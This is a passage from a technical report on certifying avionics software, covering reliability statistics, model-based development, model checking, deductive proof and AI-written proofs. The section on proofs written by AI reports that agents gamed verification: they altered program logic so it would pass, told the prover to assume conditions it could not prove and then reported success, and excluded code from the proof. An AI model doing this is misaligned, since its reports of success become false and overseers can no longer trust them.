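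Littlewood and Wright (1997), in *Some conservative stopping rules for the operational testing of safety-critical software*, consider a reactor system with the same target. For a system that acts on demand, the probability of *n* successes in a row is (1 − *p*)ⁿ, where *p* is the probability of failure on each demand. With *p* at 0.001, this falls to 1% after 4,603 demands, so 4,603 successes in a row give 99% confidence that *p* is no higher than 0.001. The utility planned to run 5,000 realistic demands produced by a simulator.

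They also consider what should happen if the system fails during the test. The engineers must fix the fault, but repeating the same test would be too lenient, because even a poor system would eventually pass if it were tested enough times. Under their Bayesian rule, if the first failure comes on the 1,000th demand, the repaired system must complete another 5,635 demands without failing. If it comes at the end of the original test, another 2,033 are enough, because the long run of successes before it is still evidence of reliability.

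Ashmore (2014) argues in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability* that engineers should estimate software reliability numerically wherever they can, even if the estimate is rough. Suppose an accident happens if a program and a mechanical part both fail, or if a third part fails alone. The mechanical part has a failure rate of 10⁻², and the third part has a rate of 10⁻⁵. If the safety analysis gives the program an absurdly low rate such as 10⁻³¹, the third part appears to be the main danger. But if the program's real rate is 10⁻², the program and the mechanical part fail together at a rate of 10⁻⁴ and deserve attention first.

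Ashmore, who worked at a British defence laboratory, found it practical to run enough tests for some small programs. Claiming with 99% confidence that the failure probability is no higher than one in a million per test case takes about 4.6 million successful tests. His team's setup ran and checked 320 tests a second on each processor core, so one core would need about four hours. For real-time software with a target of one failure in a million hours, the same calculation requires 4.6 million hours of failure-free testing, which he considers barely plausible.

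Other engineers object to the mathematics itself. Daniels and Tudor (2022), in *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, imagine a program that mishandles 29 February. If it starts running on 1 March 2016, it will complete 35,040 hours without failing by the end of 28 February 2020 and fail the next day. Applied to those hours, the zero-failure formula would have given 95% confidence that the program's failure rate was below about 9 × 10⁻⁵ per hour. In another of their examples, a counter overflows after 65,535 correct runs.

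Ladkin (2022), in *Evaluating Software Execution as a Bernoulli Process*, replies that such examples violate the model's requirement that every run have the same probability of failure. Littlewood and Strigini call the date example a textbook sampling mistake, because the testers should have sampled all the dates on which the program would run. This defends the mathematics, but engineers still have to know in advance which conditions matter.

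Past hours of operation count as evidence only if the new use supplies inputs in exactly the same proportions and the operators noticed every failure. In *Practical Statistical Evaluation of Critical Software*, Ladkin and Littlewood (2015) show how hard it can be to establish that these conditions hold. They describe software whose developers said it did not depend on GPS at all. When the assessors switched on a GPS jammer, the software soon stopped working as intended.

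### What approval rests on instead

DO-178C gives no guidance on predicting software failure rates from development data. Its stated reason, which Daniels and Tudor quote, is that the available methods "did not provide results in which confidence can be placed". Littlewood and Strigini thought in 1993 that approving software on other grounds gave far less assurance than was needed.

Daniels and Tudor answer that software developed to DO-178B and DO-178C has a good service record. When they wrote, that record covered nearly 30 years, and about 27,000 commercial jets were flying. They would rather put effort into better requirements and formal proof than into failure rates.

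That record is impressive, but it combines many different programs. If all 27,000 jets had run the same one, each would have needed about 111,000 failure-free hours to support a claim of 10⁻⁹ at 95% confidence. The record also accumulated after regulators had approved the software. Littlewood and Strigini point out that an appeal to 30 years of experience is an incomplete statistical argument. To complete it, someone would have to show that most past systems met the target and that following DO-178C was the reason. They suggest using such data to estimate how likely the next project is to meet the target. They expect the estimate alone to leave too high a risk of catastrophe over an aircraft type's lifetime, though testing and service experience could then reduce that risk.

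Strigini (2025) recalled at a workshop that Littlewood started asking in the 1980s how Airbus could claim to have met its 10⁻⁹ requirement for fly-by-wire aircraft. Regulators approving new level A software still rely on expert judgement that the developer's process and the aircraft's design are sound.

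## How model-based development changes the evidence

In model-based development, an engineer writes the design as a model that a computer can run, and a code generator translates the model into C. Some of the evidence then comes from running the model before any code exists, and some depends on trusting the generator.

### A design that runs

Suppose the designer of the elevator software adds a second limit, to stop the elevators from jerking. The command may change by at most 0.5° per cycle, and the program runs 40 cycles a second. In Lustre, a language for control software, the two limits take four equations:

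```
limited = if request > max then max
          else if request < -max then -max
          else request;
last    = 0.0 -> pre command;
change  = limited - last;
command = last + (if change > 0.5 then 0.5
                  else if change < -0.5 then -0.5
                  else change);
```

Here *max* is the table value for the current airspeed, *pre command* is the command from the previous cycle, and *0.0 ->* supplies a zero in the first cycle, which has no predecessor. All four equations hold in every cycle, so their order on the page doesn't matter. The commercial tool SCADE uses a language descended from Lustre. Simulink, from MathWorks, shows the same kind of design as a diagram, in which lines carry values between blocks that add, compare or delay them.

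To simulate the model, the engineer supplies inputs and reads off the outputs. In this run the pilot asks for 12° at 250 knots, and the airspeed signal fails in cycle 22:

| Cycle | Request | Limit (*max*) | Command |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12° | 10° | 0.5° |
| 2 | 12° | 10° | 1.0° |
| 20 | 12° | 10° | 10.0° |
| 21 | 12° | 10° | 10.0° |
| 22 | 12° | 3° | 9.5° |
| 23 | 12° | 3° | 9.0° |
| 35 | 12° | 3° | 3.0° |

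The model does not meet the high-level requirement that the software use the smallest table value, 3°, when the airspeed signal is invalid. It applies the new limit last, so the command takes 14 cycles, about a third of a second, to come back down to 3°.

Finding such a mistake at this stage is the method's main attraction. Brat's *Reducing V&V cost of flight critical systems* reports that developers introduce 80–90% of faults between writing the requirements and writing the code, but the usual process catches 96% of faults in testing, when fixing them can require redesign.

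### From the diagram to the flight computer

*Orion GN&C Model Based Development*, by Jackson and Henry, describes how NASA used model-based development for the guidance, navigation and control software of its Orion spacecraft. Engineers drew the algorithms in Simulink and ran them against a simulated spacecraft. They wrote unit tests for each model and aimed for 100% model coverage, meaning that the tests exercise every part of the diagram that the tool tracks. They then generated C++ from the models and ran the same tests on that code. Later tests used software emulations of the flight processor and the actual Orion processors.

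Full coverage of the model did not guarantee full coverage of the code. The code generator left out some blocks, removed paths that could never run and added protection against integer overflow. A block that multiplies two matrices has no branches in the diagram, but its C++ version contains nested loops.

Running the code on the flight processors also exposed problems that simulation had not, mostly inefficient execution. A desktop simulation can take any amount of time to compute the right command, whereas Orion's control functions run 40 times a second and must share the processor with other software.

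### What DO-331 accepts from a simulation

DO-331, the companion document for model-based development, defines two kinds of model (MathWorks, 2024). A specification model expresses high-level requirements, such as what a component does and how it connects to others, and leaves out the component's internal data and control flow. A design model contains the low-level requirements and the architecture. Any model from which a tool generates source code is a design model, which includes the four elevator equations.

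The model needs requirements above it, whichever kind it is. *DO-178C / ED-12C Model Based Supplement* (Lionne, 2011), by a co-chair of the group that wrote the supplement, lists this among the supplement's basic concepts. Without a separate statement about invalid airspeed, nobody could call the elevator model wrong, because it would be the only account of what the software should do. Simulation cases must also come from those parent requirements. If one model serves as both the high-level and the low-level requirements, the developer has to test the executable code against both the model and its parent requirements.

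How far simulation can replace other evidence depends on what is being checked. MathWorks' *Qualified Model Verification* lists several objectives for checking the model that simulation can satisfy, including compliance with the high-level requirements and accuracy of the algorithms. Evidence about the executable code is harder to get through simulation. TASKING's *DO-331/ED-216 Model-Based Development and Verification Supplement* (2026), a guide from a company that sells testing tools, quotes the rules for this.

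| Question | Evidence from simulation | Evidence that must come from the code |
|---|---|---|
| Does the model meet its parent requirements? | Can be enough | None |
| Does the executable code meet the high-level requirements? | Partial, if the same model generated the code | Selected tests in the target environment |
| Did the tests cover the code's structure? | Partial | Additional verification on the target |
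| Does the executable code meet the low-level requirements? | None | Tests |
| Does the code work with the flight hardware? | None | Tests on that hardware |

The fourth row follows from the source of the cases. A design model is the set of low-level requirements, so running it can't show whether another program matches it. Model coverage doesn't remove the need for structural coverage, although certification authorities may agree to exceptions case by case.

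### Why a code generator needs qualification

A developer can use any code generator, provided that people then review and test its output as if a programmer had written it. To skip those checks, the developer needs tool qualification, and the required level depends on what an error in the tool could do. Rapita Systems, another maker of verification tools, tabulates the levels, of which TQL-1 is the most demanding:

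| What a tool error could do | Example | Level A | Level B | Level C | Level D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Put a fault into the flight software | Code generator | TQL-1 | TQL-2 | TQL-3 | TQL-4 |
| Miss a fault, where the developer has dropped a further check because of the tool | Proof tool that also replaces another activity | TQL-4 | TQL-4 | TQL-5 | TQL-5 |
| Miss a fault in the item that the tool checks | Checker for coding rules | TQL-5 | TQL-5 | TQL-5 | TQL-5 |

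The middle row is stricter than the last at levels A and B because DO-178C relies on several overlapping checks, and the developer is removing one of them. Pothon (2013) says in *DO-330/ED-215 Benefits of the New Tool Qualification Document* that qualifying a code generator takes similar effort to that for the flight software. The toolmaker has to write down every translation rule, verify that the rules are correct and test that the tool follows them.

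In return, the applicant may claim most of the objectives for source code, including compliance with the low-level requirements and traceability to them, without reviewing the code line by line. Someone still has to confirm that the generator processed every model file, and to use the generated code to work out the program's longest running time and stack use.

Low-level testing can shrink as well. Pothon says the applicant can test against the low-level requirements as usual, use tests based on the requirements above the model, or verify a representative set of models once, while qualifying the generator, rather than for each software version. The savings could be large. Sun and colleagues consider a program of 250,000 lines with 25 lines per function, which makes 10,000 functions at two days each. They put the total at 50 person-years, but 20,000 days is about 90 person-years at 220 working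 days a year.

None of this applies to an unqualified generator, even if it has never made a mistake, because nobody has produced the evidence that it translates correctly. To avoid the cost of qualifying the generator, the applicant can check its output with a second, qualified tool. The applicant then has to show that a single error can't affect both tools, for instance through a shared library.

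Qualification covers only the translation. As Pothon puts it, "What is in the model is in the code", and that includes the model's mistakes.

### When the tests come from the model too

Tools can also generate tests from a model. They search for inputs that exercise each part of the model and record its output as the expected result. For cycle 22 of the elevator run, such a tool would record 9.5°. The generated code also returns 9.5°, so the test passes. Every other test passes too, even though the software breaks its high-level requirement.

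Those tests can reveal an error by the code generator or the compiler, which matters most when the generator is unqualified. But they compare the model with code generated from it, so only a test whose expected value came from the parent requirement, 3.0°, would fail.

Handwritten code has a milder form of the same problem, since code that follows a wrong low-level requirement will pass tests based on it. But a programmer and a tester both have to read the requirement, and either might ask why the limit on sudden movement takes priority over the one that protects the tail. When tools produce both the code and the tests, nobody has to read the model again. In the newer Airbus process that Brahmi and colleagues describe, tools derive code skeletons and the checks on test outputs from formal low-level requirements, but programmers still have to read the requirements to fill in the functions.

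DO-331 protects against this by requiring a model to have parent requirements, which works only if they are detailed enough to test against. On Orion they often weren't, so the team wrote additional requirements for each unit, linked them to the higher-level specification, and based the unit tests on them. But an engineer who writes such requirements by looking at the finished diagram can copy its mistakes into them, and the tests are then derived from the model again.

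### What projects have reported

Orion's figures are encouraging, though Jackson and Henry worked on the project. By the critical design review, the team had generated more than 60,000 lines of code without needing time in the schedule to write those algorithms by hand. Simulation had been thorough enough that later testing found very few errors in the models.

The project required extra work early on. Many engineers had to learn the tools, which were slow on a project of this size. The team wrote 155 modelling rules and guidelines, automated 68 checks and built its own library of blocks, because some standard ones didn't work with the code generator. The generator's new C++ option had many incompatibilities that needed workarounds. Jackson and Henry left the comparison with handwritten code to later papers, so their account doesn't show whether the project saved money overall.

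An independent study of another NASA mission was less favourable. *Benefits and Challenges of Model-based Software Engineering*, by Goseva-Popstojanova, Kyanko and Nkwocha, analysed 380 bug reports from a mission that had generated about 18% of its code, some of it from state charts, which are diagrams of a system's modes and the events that switch between them. New files generated from state charts needed an average of 3.21 fixes each, compared with 3.24 for new handwritten files. Files generated from dictionaries of commands and telemetry needed only 0.24, but they mostly defined data structures and contained no behaviour that could go wrong.

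The models also didn't help developers find most of the bugs earlier. Integration testing of the flight software found 59% of the bugs, and unit testing found only 6%. Most of the code was handwritten, so these figures reflect the project more than its models. But the developers didn't find testing the state charts very useful, partly because the charts at first left out abnormal conditions.

Goseva-Popstojanova and colleagues knew of no bug in the flight software that came from the mission's code generators. The mission team built those generators as rigorously as the flight software and tested their output in the same way as handwritten code. The study recommends the same testing for other projects. There is little broader evidence on cost. A review cited in the study covered 25 papers and found both gains and losses in productivity, mostly in small studies.

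### Checking a model against formal requirements

A model checker searches for any sequence of inputs that would break a stated requirement, while a simulation runs only chosen inputs. NASA has built two tools to make model checking practical for Simulink users.

The first tool, FRET, translates requirements written in restricted English into logic. *Adventures in FRET and Specification* (2025) describes the format, in which the elevator requirement might read "whenever airspeed_invalid the limiter shall immediately satisfy command <= 3 & command >= -3". The second tool, CoCoSim, combines such requirements with the Simulink model and passes both to a model checker. For the elevator model, the checker would find a failure like the one in cycle 22, and CoCoSim could replay it as a simulation.

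FRET might catch the problem even earlier. *Plenty to FRET About* (2026) lists realisability checking among FRET's functions, which determines whether any component could satisfy all the requirements together. If the engineers also wrote down the limit of 0.5° per cycle, the check would fail, because a command of 10° can't drop to 3° at once and also change by only 0.5°. They would have to decide which limit to relax before anyone drew a diagram.

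Brat reports a trial of CoCoSim on a Simulink model of a transport aircraft, with 20 guidance requirements adapted from those for the Boeing 737. His team verified 17 of them. Ten needed no special treatment, one needed testing as well, and six had to be split into smaller claims. The three unverified requirements described behaviour missing from the model. Verifying one of the split requirements, about climbing at a set rate, also required people to assume that the control surfaces carry out their commands and that the sensor signals are correct. The assumption about the sensors was false on the two 737 MAX flights that crashed.

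Using the tools together still takes manual work. *Supporting Software Formal Verification with Large Language Models* (2025) notes that engineers have to match the names in the requirements to signals in the model, build some complex requirements by hand and understand several specialised tools.

The checker must also interpret the diagram exactly as Simulink does, which is difficult. With 8-bit integers (−128 to 127), Simulink computes 127 × 2 as −2 or 127, depending on a setting. A block that calculates 1 ÷ 3 × 12 returns 4, although rounding after each step would give 0. In *Bit-Precise Conformance Testing of Simulink Model Checkers*, Ishii, Tomita and colleagues (2026) ran single blocks in the simulator and tested whether model checkers could confirm the results. MathWorks' own checker, Simulink Design Verifier, passed 94% of the tests in its 2020 version and 96% in its 2025 version.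 The failures included wrong answers, crashes and timeouts. A third-party checker passed every test, but only after the researchers had fixed many bugs in it with the help of the experiments.

A developer who wants certification credit from a model checker has to justify trusting it. In *Qualification of a Model Checker for Avionics Software Verification*, Wagner, Mebsout and colleagues tried two ways to do this for Kind 2, the model checker that NASA's tools use. They first assembled the documents needed to qualify Kind 2 itself. They then had Kind 2 produce a certificate with each proof, so that a separate proof checker could verify the result and only the proof checker would need to be qualified.

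## How static analysis, model checking and proof examine code

A test shows what a program does with one set of inputs. Abstract interpretation, model checking and deductive proof can each cover every input without running the program. They differ in what they can prove and how much human work they require.

Suppose the airspeed sensor in the elevator system delivers a whole number from 0 to 4,095. A short C function converts the reading to knots and keeps the result between 50 and 450:

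```
int airspeed(int raw)        /* 0 to 4095 */
{
    int v = raw * 8 / 50;    /* knots */
    int out = v;
    if (out > 450) out = 450;
    if (out < 50)  out = 50;
    return out;
}
```

The largest integer the processor can store in its 16 bits is 32,767. If *raw* × 8 went above that, the product would typically wrap round to a large negative number, which the last limit would turn into 50 knots. The elevator table would then allow deflections meant for very slow flight while the aircraft was at its fastest. A tester could rule this out by trying all 4,096 readings, but a function that took eight readings would have about 8 × 10²⁸ combinations.

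### Abstract interpretation

An abstract interpreter works through the code with ranges in place of single values:

| Expression | Range |
|---|---|
| *raw* | 0 to 4,095 |
| *raw* × 8 | 0 to 32,760 |
| *v* | 0 to 655 |
| *out* after the upper limit | 0 to 450 |
| *out* after the lower limit | 50 to 450 |

The tool follows both branches of each *if* and merges the results. If *out* is above 450, the code sets it to 450. Otherwise it is already between 0 and 450, so the merged range is 0 to 450. The largest possible product is seven below the processor's limit, which proves that the multiplication never overflows, assuming the sensor's readings stay within its range. A reading of 4,096 would give 32,768, which exceeds the limit by one.

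Now suppose a programmer adds a line for the maintenance log that records how much the limits removed, in hundredths of a knot:

```
int cut = (v - out) * 100;
```

The tool has *v* between 0 and 655 and *out* between 50 and 450, so it calculates that their difference is between −450 and 605. Multiplying by 100 gives a range of −45,000 to 60,500, and the tool warns of an overflow. The warning is a false alarm, because the limits never lower *v* by more than 205 knots or raise it by more than 50, so the true range is −5,000 to 20,500. The tool misses this because it stores a range for each variable but no record that *out* came from *v*. A more elaborate analysis that also tracks differences between variables would avoid the false alarm but would need more computation.

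NASA's analyser IKOS, which Brat describes, has the same weakness. When checking for out-of-bounds array accesses, it gave no warnings on four of seven programs, most of them flight controllers. On the other three, 6%, 7% and 11% of the checks produced warnings. Brat traces most of the warnings in one program to loops, where the ranges don't record how the variable that the loop tests is related to the array index.

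Toolmakers can reduce false alarms by tailoring an analyser to one family of programs. In *Formal Verification of Avionics Software Products*, Souyris, Wiels and colleagues describe how this worked at Airbus with Astrée, which checks for run-time errors such as overflow and division by zero. Astrée's developers had specialised it for control programs generated from SCADE models, and it gave almost no false alarms on these programs, even with 500,000 lines of code.

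### Why no tool gets every program right

An analysis is sound if, given its stated assumptions, it never declares a property true when it can be false. A sound tool may raise false alarms, but it never misses an error of the kind it looks for. Brat's paper reverses this definition, calling an analyser sound if it never reports an error where there is none.

No tool can avoid both missed errors and false alarms on all programs. If a tool always finished and always determined correctly whether a program can divide by zero, it could also determine whether any given program ever finishes. This is because adding a division by zero as the last line of a program that contains no division creates a new program that divides by zero exactly when the original reaches its end. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no general procedure can determine whether any given program finishes.

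A flight computer has finite memory, so in principle a tool could list every state the computer can be in. But even 16 kilobytes of memory has 2¹³¹⁰⁷² possible states, so practical tools have to compromise. Many commercial bug finders accept missed errors to keep false alarms rare, which suits a team that wants to fix as many bugs as it can in a week. Evidence that an error is absent requires a sound tool, meaning one that misses no errors of the kind it checks for, and somebody then has to examine every alarm.

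### Running time and memory

The elevator program runs 40 times a second, so each run must finish within 25 milliseconds. Testers can time thousands of runs without encountering the slowest one, because it may need an unusual path through the code while the processor's fast memory holds none of the required data. Tests can also miss the program's greatest use of the stack, the memory in which it keeps track of unfinished function calls. If a rare sequence of nested calls needs more stack memory than the developers set aside, the program fails in flight.

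Abstract interpretation is well suited to analysing both running time and stack use. Airbus uses a tool called aiT for running times, which works by abstract interpretation, according to Souyris and colleagues. Another tool, Stackanalyzer, computes an upper bound on stack use. When these tools lose precision, they overestimate, so the developer may have to leave processor time or memory unused.

### Model checking

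Some errors depend on the order of events, which ranges of values describe poorly. A model checker explores the states a system can reach. *Software Model Checking Takes Off* (Miller, Whalen and Cofer, 2010) illustrates this with a microwave oven that has three modes: setup, cooking and suspended. While cooking, the oven counts down the remaining steps, and opening the door should suspend cooking. The model checker checks whether the door is always closed while the oven is cooking.

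The simplest kind of model checker starts from the initial state and works out every state that the oven could reach in one step, under every combination of inputs. It adds the new ones to a list and repeats the process from each of them until nothing new appears. If no state on the list breaks the property, the property holds for input sequences of any length. If one does, the path to it is a counterexample. For the oven, the checker found this one in a few seconds:

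| Step | Start button | Door | Mode | Steps remaining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | not pressed | open | setup | 0 |
| 2 | pressed | closed | cooking | 1 |
| 3 | not pressed | open | cooking | 0 |

In step 3, the diagram allowed either suspending cooking because the door was open or counting down and continuing to cook. The designer had given the countdown priority. After Miller and colleagues swapped the priorities, the checker confirmed that the property held in all reachable states.

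Even this toy oven model has about 9.8 million states. The cooking time and the steps remaining can each take 640 values, there are three modes, and the three yes-or-no inputs have eight combinations, which gives 640 × 640 × 3 × 8 = 9,830,400. Adding another 640-value counter would raise the number to 6.3 billion, and three independent ovens would have almost 10²¹ combined states.

Symbolic model checkers handle such numbers by storing a formula that describes a whole set of states. The formula "cooking with the door open", for example, covers more than a million states of the oven, because it applies whatever the counters contain. Miller and colleagues used one such checker, NuSMV, on models with over 10¹²⁰ reachable states. NuSMV's speed depends heavily on how the model is written. In one case, optimising the translation from the engineers' diagram cut the checking time from more than 29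 hours to less than a second.

### Deductive proof

For a deductive proof, an engineer writes down what a function may assume and what it must achieve. In ACSL, the specification language of the C analysis toolbox Frama-C, a contract for the airspeed function could be:

```
/*@ requires 0 <= raw <= 4095;
    ensures  50 <= \result <= 450; */
```

The *requires* line is the precondition, which every caller must respect, and the *ensures* line is the postcondition. A tool then works backwards from the postcondition, asking at each line what must be true beforehand for the rest to succeed:

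- At the return, *out* must be between 50 and 450.
- Before the lower limit, *out* must be at most 450, because that line raises anything too small.
- Before the upper limit, *out* can be anything, because that line brings down anything too large.

The two limits therefore guarantee the postcondition for any value of *v*. The multiplication still has to stay within 16 bits, which leaves this condition to prove:

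if 0 ≤ *raw* ≤ 4,095, then −32,768 ≤ 8 × *raw* ≤ 32,767

The tool passes the condition to a solver, a program that searches for values that would make it false. Only a reading of at least 4,096 or below −4,096 could cause an overflow, and the precondition excludes both, so the solver reports that the condition always holds. If the engineer had written 4,096 in the precondition by mistake, the solver could have returned that value as a counterexample.

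This contract is too weak, because a function that always returned 100 knots would satisfy it. The engineer could add that the result must equal *raw* × 8 / 50 whenever that value lies between 50 and 450. But a function that returned 50 knots for every speed above 450 would also satisfy the new contract, and it would be as dangerous as the overflow. The proof would not reveal that the contract fails to specify which value to return above 450.

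Loops require more human work. Suppose the program adds up eight readings to average them. The tool can't work backwards through the loop without an invariant, which is a statement that holds before and after every pass. A suitable invariant here is that after *i* readings the total is between 0 and 4,095 × *i*. It holds at the start, when the total and *i* are both zero, and it still holds after each pass because a reading adds at most 4,095. After eight readings the total is at most 32,760, which just fits. This invariant is easy to find, but finding one for complicated code can take an expert days.

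Airbus has used this technique on flight software since 2002, with a tool called Caveat. Engineers write formal low-level requirements during design, then prove separately that each C function meets them, using stand-ins for any functions it calls. Souyris and colleagues point out that this doesn't catch errors caused by wrong assumptions about what a called function does. They were working on proofs that cover groups of functions together.

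| | Abstract interpretation | Model checking | Deductive proof |
|---|---|---|---|
| What goes in | Code and the ranges of its inputs | A model or program, and properties | Code, contracts and loop invariants |
| Main human work | Examining alarms | Writing properties, simplifying the model, interpreting counterexamples | Writing contracts and invariants, guiding the prover |
| What success proves | Certain kinds of error can't occur | The properties hold in every reachable state | The function meets its contract for every permitted input |
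| Usual failure | False alarms | The checker runs out of time or memory | The proof stalls, or the contract omits something important |

### Model checking against testing at Rockwell Collins

Rockwell Collins tried model checking on several of its avionics products. The largest was the software that decides what appears on each cockpit screen, including after a screen or computer fails. Its Simulink model contained 16,117 blocks, and one of its five parts had 1.5 × 10³⁷ reachable states. The team checked 563 properties and found 98 errors in early versions. By the end of the project, the product's own developers were rerunning the checks after every design change. Miller's *Lessons From Twenty Years of Industrial Formal Methods* also describes an earlier study of an autopilot's mode logic, where model checking found 17 errors. The product's engineers thought that reviews and tests could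 have missed 13 of them and would probably have missed one more.

Those studies had no comparison group. The US Air Force funded a study that compared model checking with testing on flight control software for a Lockheed Martin drone. The software compares three copies of each sensor and decides which to trust. One team at Lockheed Martin tested it, while a team at Rockwell Collins checked 62 properties with NuSMV. Both worked from the same requirements and communicated only through one engineer. Model checking found 12 errors and testing found none.

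The published accounts disagree about how much effort testing and model checking took. The 2010 paper reports that the testers spent "almost half as much time" as the model checkers, but Miller's later paper says "almost half again as much", meaning about one and a half times as much. The later version is almost certainly right. Storm (2009), in *Toward Practical Formal Analysis of Flight Control Systems*, gives Lockheed Martin's split of the effort as 60% testing and 40% model checking, and Cofer, Whalen and Miller report that model checking took one-third less time.

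The count of 12 errors to none still overstates the difference. Three of the 12 concerned requirements that the demonstration software didn't implement yet, one was a duplicate, and two led to changes in the requirements. Lockheed Martin rated none of the remaining six serious enough to affect the safety of flight. The testing was also incomplete, and Storm estimates that a full test programme would probably have found three of the six. The other three involved intermittent failures, or several failures in quick succession, which testers would struggle to produce.

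The hours aren't quite comparable either, because the total for model checking includes diagnosing and fixing the errors, while the total for testing covers only writing, running and correcting tests. Model checking's real advantage in effort may therefore have been larger. But the figures cover recurring work and apparently exclude the effort of extending Rockwell Collins's translation tool to handle Lockheed Martin's models. The researchers had also looked for a part of the software made up of yes-or-no values and short lists of modes, because model checkers handle those well.

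In the next phase of the project, by contrast, the software that calculates commands for the drone's six control surfaces used floating-point numbers, the computer's version of decimals, throughout. The checker couldn't handle them, so the team converted them to integers and lost some precision. The analysis found five errors, which the team could confirm in the original model, but because the analysis was no longer sound, it couldn't prove there were no others.

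In 2020, Herencia-Zapana, Lopez and colleagues noted in *Formal Verification Tool Evaluation For Unmanned Aircraft Containing Complex Functions* that few other direct comparisons exist. In their own trial at General Electric, analysing seven requirements and producing 30 tests took 19 hours with formal tools and 25 without. The work before test generation took 18 hours with the formal tools and 5 without, but the formal approach then made up the time by generating the tests automatically. With seven requirements and one engineer, the trial is too small to support firm conclusions, and it measured the time needed to prepare tests, not to prove anything about code.

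### Proofs written by AI

Deductive proof takes so much labor that it has usually been limited to small, critical pieces of software. When Rockwell Collins first proved the built-in code of a microprocessor correct in the 1990s, the work took 308 hours per instruction. The next processor took 38 hours per instruction, partly because the team could reuse earlier work and partly because the design was simpler. More recently, specifying and proving a parser for X.509 security certificates took five months of manual work, according to *SpecAgent* (2026). That paper's AI system, which writes ACSL contracts and invariants for Frama-C, needed an average of 28 minutes and $0.62 per program. It was tested on programs other than the parser, so the two times don't show how much faster it is than manual work.

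AI suits verification work because a conventional program checks the result. A language model's proof is as good as a mathematician's if the checker accepts it, and a failed attempt does little harm. General coding agents now do this work without being specially built for it. In *Harnessing Code Agents for Automatic Software Verification* (2026), researchers gave whole theorems to Claude Code, a general coding agent, and got better results than with systems built for proving. In *Towards Agentic Proof Harness Engineering* (2026), agents prepared parts of two widely used C projects, curl and libuv, so that existing verifiers could analyse them, and the verifiers then exposed past bugs in the projects.

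*The Prover Is the Judge* (Philipp, 2026) gives the most direct evidence on how much human effort proof takes. Philipp had AI agents write and verify security software in SPARK, a subset of the Ada language designed for proof. For one encryption scheme, the agents needed about six hours of human supervision, while a junior developer had taken about six weeks over a comparable implementation and proof. The supervision took roughly one-fortieth of the developer's time, or one-twentieth if the time spent preparing the agents is included. Philipp calls this single comparison illustrative. For that scheme and most of the others, the agents proved only that run-time errors can't occur, and relied on tests to show that the encryption was correct.

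In *Extending concurrent separation logic to the hardware level*, Kaashoek and Zeldovich (2026) used AI agents to verify xv6, a small operating system that MIT uses for teaching, in 102 days. The system has 6,657 lines of C and assembly code, and the proof has about 1.6 million lines, or some 240 for each line of the program. The proof covers the compiled machine code running on several processors at once, including what happens when the power fails. The work exposed 11 bugs in xv6 and its programs. In one, creating too many links to a file overflowed a counter, and deleting a link then crashed the system. Whenever the researchers changed xv6 and recompiled it, an agent repaired the proofs within hours. They doubt human experts would have wanted to do those repairs.

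Kaashoek and Zeldovich still had to decide what to prove themselves, and changing a specification took longer than any other step. They wrote about three times as much text in prompts as in their paper. Late in the project, they learned that their theorem about recovering from a crash was worthless because it assumed that every restart began with a fresh copy of the original disk. An agent had recorded the problem in a long project document that they hadn't read in full. They have since proved a theorem that covers files surviving a restart.

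Agents can also pass verification by making it easier. *DafnyPro* (2026) reports that language models sometimes altered a program's logic to pass, and adds a check against this. One of Philipp's agents couldn't prove some conditions, so it told the prover to assume them and reported success. After he banned that, agents excluded parts of the code from the proof instead. A fixed specification and an automatic comparison with the original code would prevent some of these workarounds, but some exclusions are legitimate, so Philipp relied on human review.

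Other mistakes involved no trick. In Philipp's implementation of SSH, a protocol for secure remote login, an agent swapped two fields in the calculation of the encryption keys. Every proof succeeded because no specification covered the order of the fields. The error appeared only when the program exchanged encrypted data with an independent implementation.

Judging by these projects, AI has probably cut the labour of writing proofs substantially, although none of the projects included a controlled comparison or produced flight software. An avionics developer would still have to write contracts that capture the requirements and have someone else review the contracts.

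## What happens when proof replaces tests

A developer who has proved that a C function meets its contract still has to persuade a regulator to accept the proof in place of the function's tests. Under DO-178B this took a special agreement. Moy and colleagues recount that when Airbus first replaced some unit tests with proof, it had to present the change to the certification authorities as an alternative method of compliance. Since 2011, DO-333 has made replacing tests with proof a standard option. The developer must use a sound analysis, show why it is sound and justify every assumption the analysis relies on.

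### Four activities in place of coverage

A proof runs no code, so structural coverage can't measure how thorough it is. DO-333 replaces the measurement with four activities for finding the problems a coverage gap can reveal. The airspeed function from the previous section can serve as an example. It converts a sensor reading to knots and keeps the result between 50 and 450.

The developer has to confirm that every requirement has a proof and that the proof's assumptions hold. The proof for the airspeed function, for example, assumes a reading between 0 and 4,095, and someone has to show from the hardware documents that the sensor can't deliver anything else.

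The requirements must also be complete, meaning they state an output for every input condition and the input conditions for every output. Here they could be three cases: return 50 below 50 knots, the speed itself from 50 to 450, and 450 above 450. A solver can check that the cases leave no gap and don't overlap. This check would have caught the weak contract in the previous section, which didn't specify what to return above 450. It would not reveal that the upper limit should have been 400, or that nobody had considered a broken sensor. Moy and colleagues accept that formal methods can't detect missing requirements in general, so people also review the requirements. Brown, Delseny and colleagues, members of the group that drafted DO-333, write in *Guidance for Using Formal Methods in a Certification Context* that structural coverage is required again if the developer can't demonstrate completeness.

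For the dataflow activity, a tool traces which inputs can influence each output. The airspeed output, for example, should depend only on the sensor reading. If the flap position can also affect it, either a requirement is missing or the code is wrong.

The remaining problem is extraneous code, which people have to find by review or by an analysis "other than formal". Suppose the airspeed function contains a branch for readings above 5,000. No reading gets that high, so the proof succeeds whatever the branch does. A coverage tool would have listed the branch as unexecuted. No analysis tool can reliably find every such line, because of the limit that Turing proved. Testing has the advantage here, because finding extraneous code after a proof depends on an attentive reader.

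When the proof is about source code, someone must also review whether the formal version of each requirement captures the informal one, and the developer must show that the properties proved of the source code still hold for the compiled program. Brown and colleagues expected testing to remain mandatory and the main way of verifying executable code.

### Unit proof at Airbus

Airbus has replaced some unit tests with proof in critical software for the A380 and A350 airliners and the A400M military transport. For each C function, the work goes like this:

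1. During detailed design, an engineer writes the low-level requirements as a formal contract and records which inputs may influence which outputs.
2. A programmer writes the function.
3. An engineer sets up the proof, with stand-ins for any functions that this one calls.
4. The tool extracts the data and control flow from the code, and the engineer compares them with the design.
5. The tool tries to prove that the code meets the contract.
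6. The engineer examines whatever the tool could not prove.

Engineers also analyse the compiler's output, to confirm that compilation preserves what they proved, and read through the source code for unreachable lines.

Airbus still tested the assembled program against the high-level requirements, because these stayed in ordinary language. It also tested the program's timing and its behaviour on the hardware. Even with the extra analyses, Moy and colleagues report that unit proof took less effort overall than unit testing, particularly because it made maintenance easier. They give no figures for the saving, and one of them worked at Airbus.

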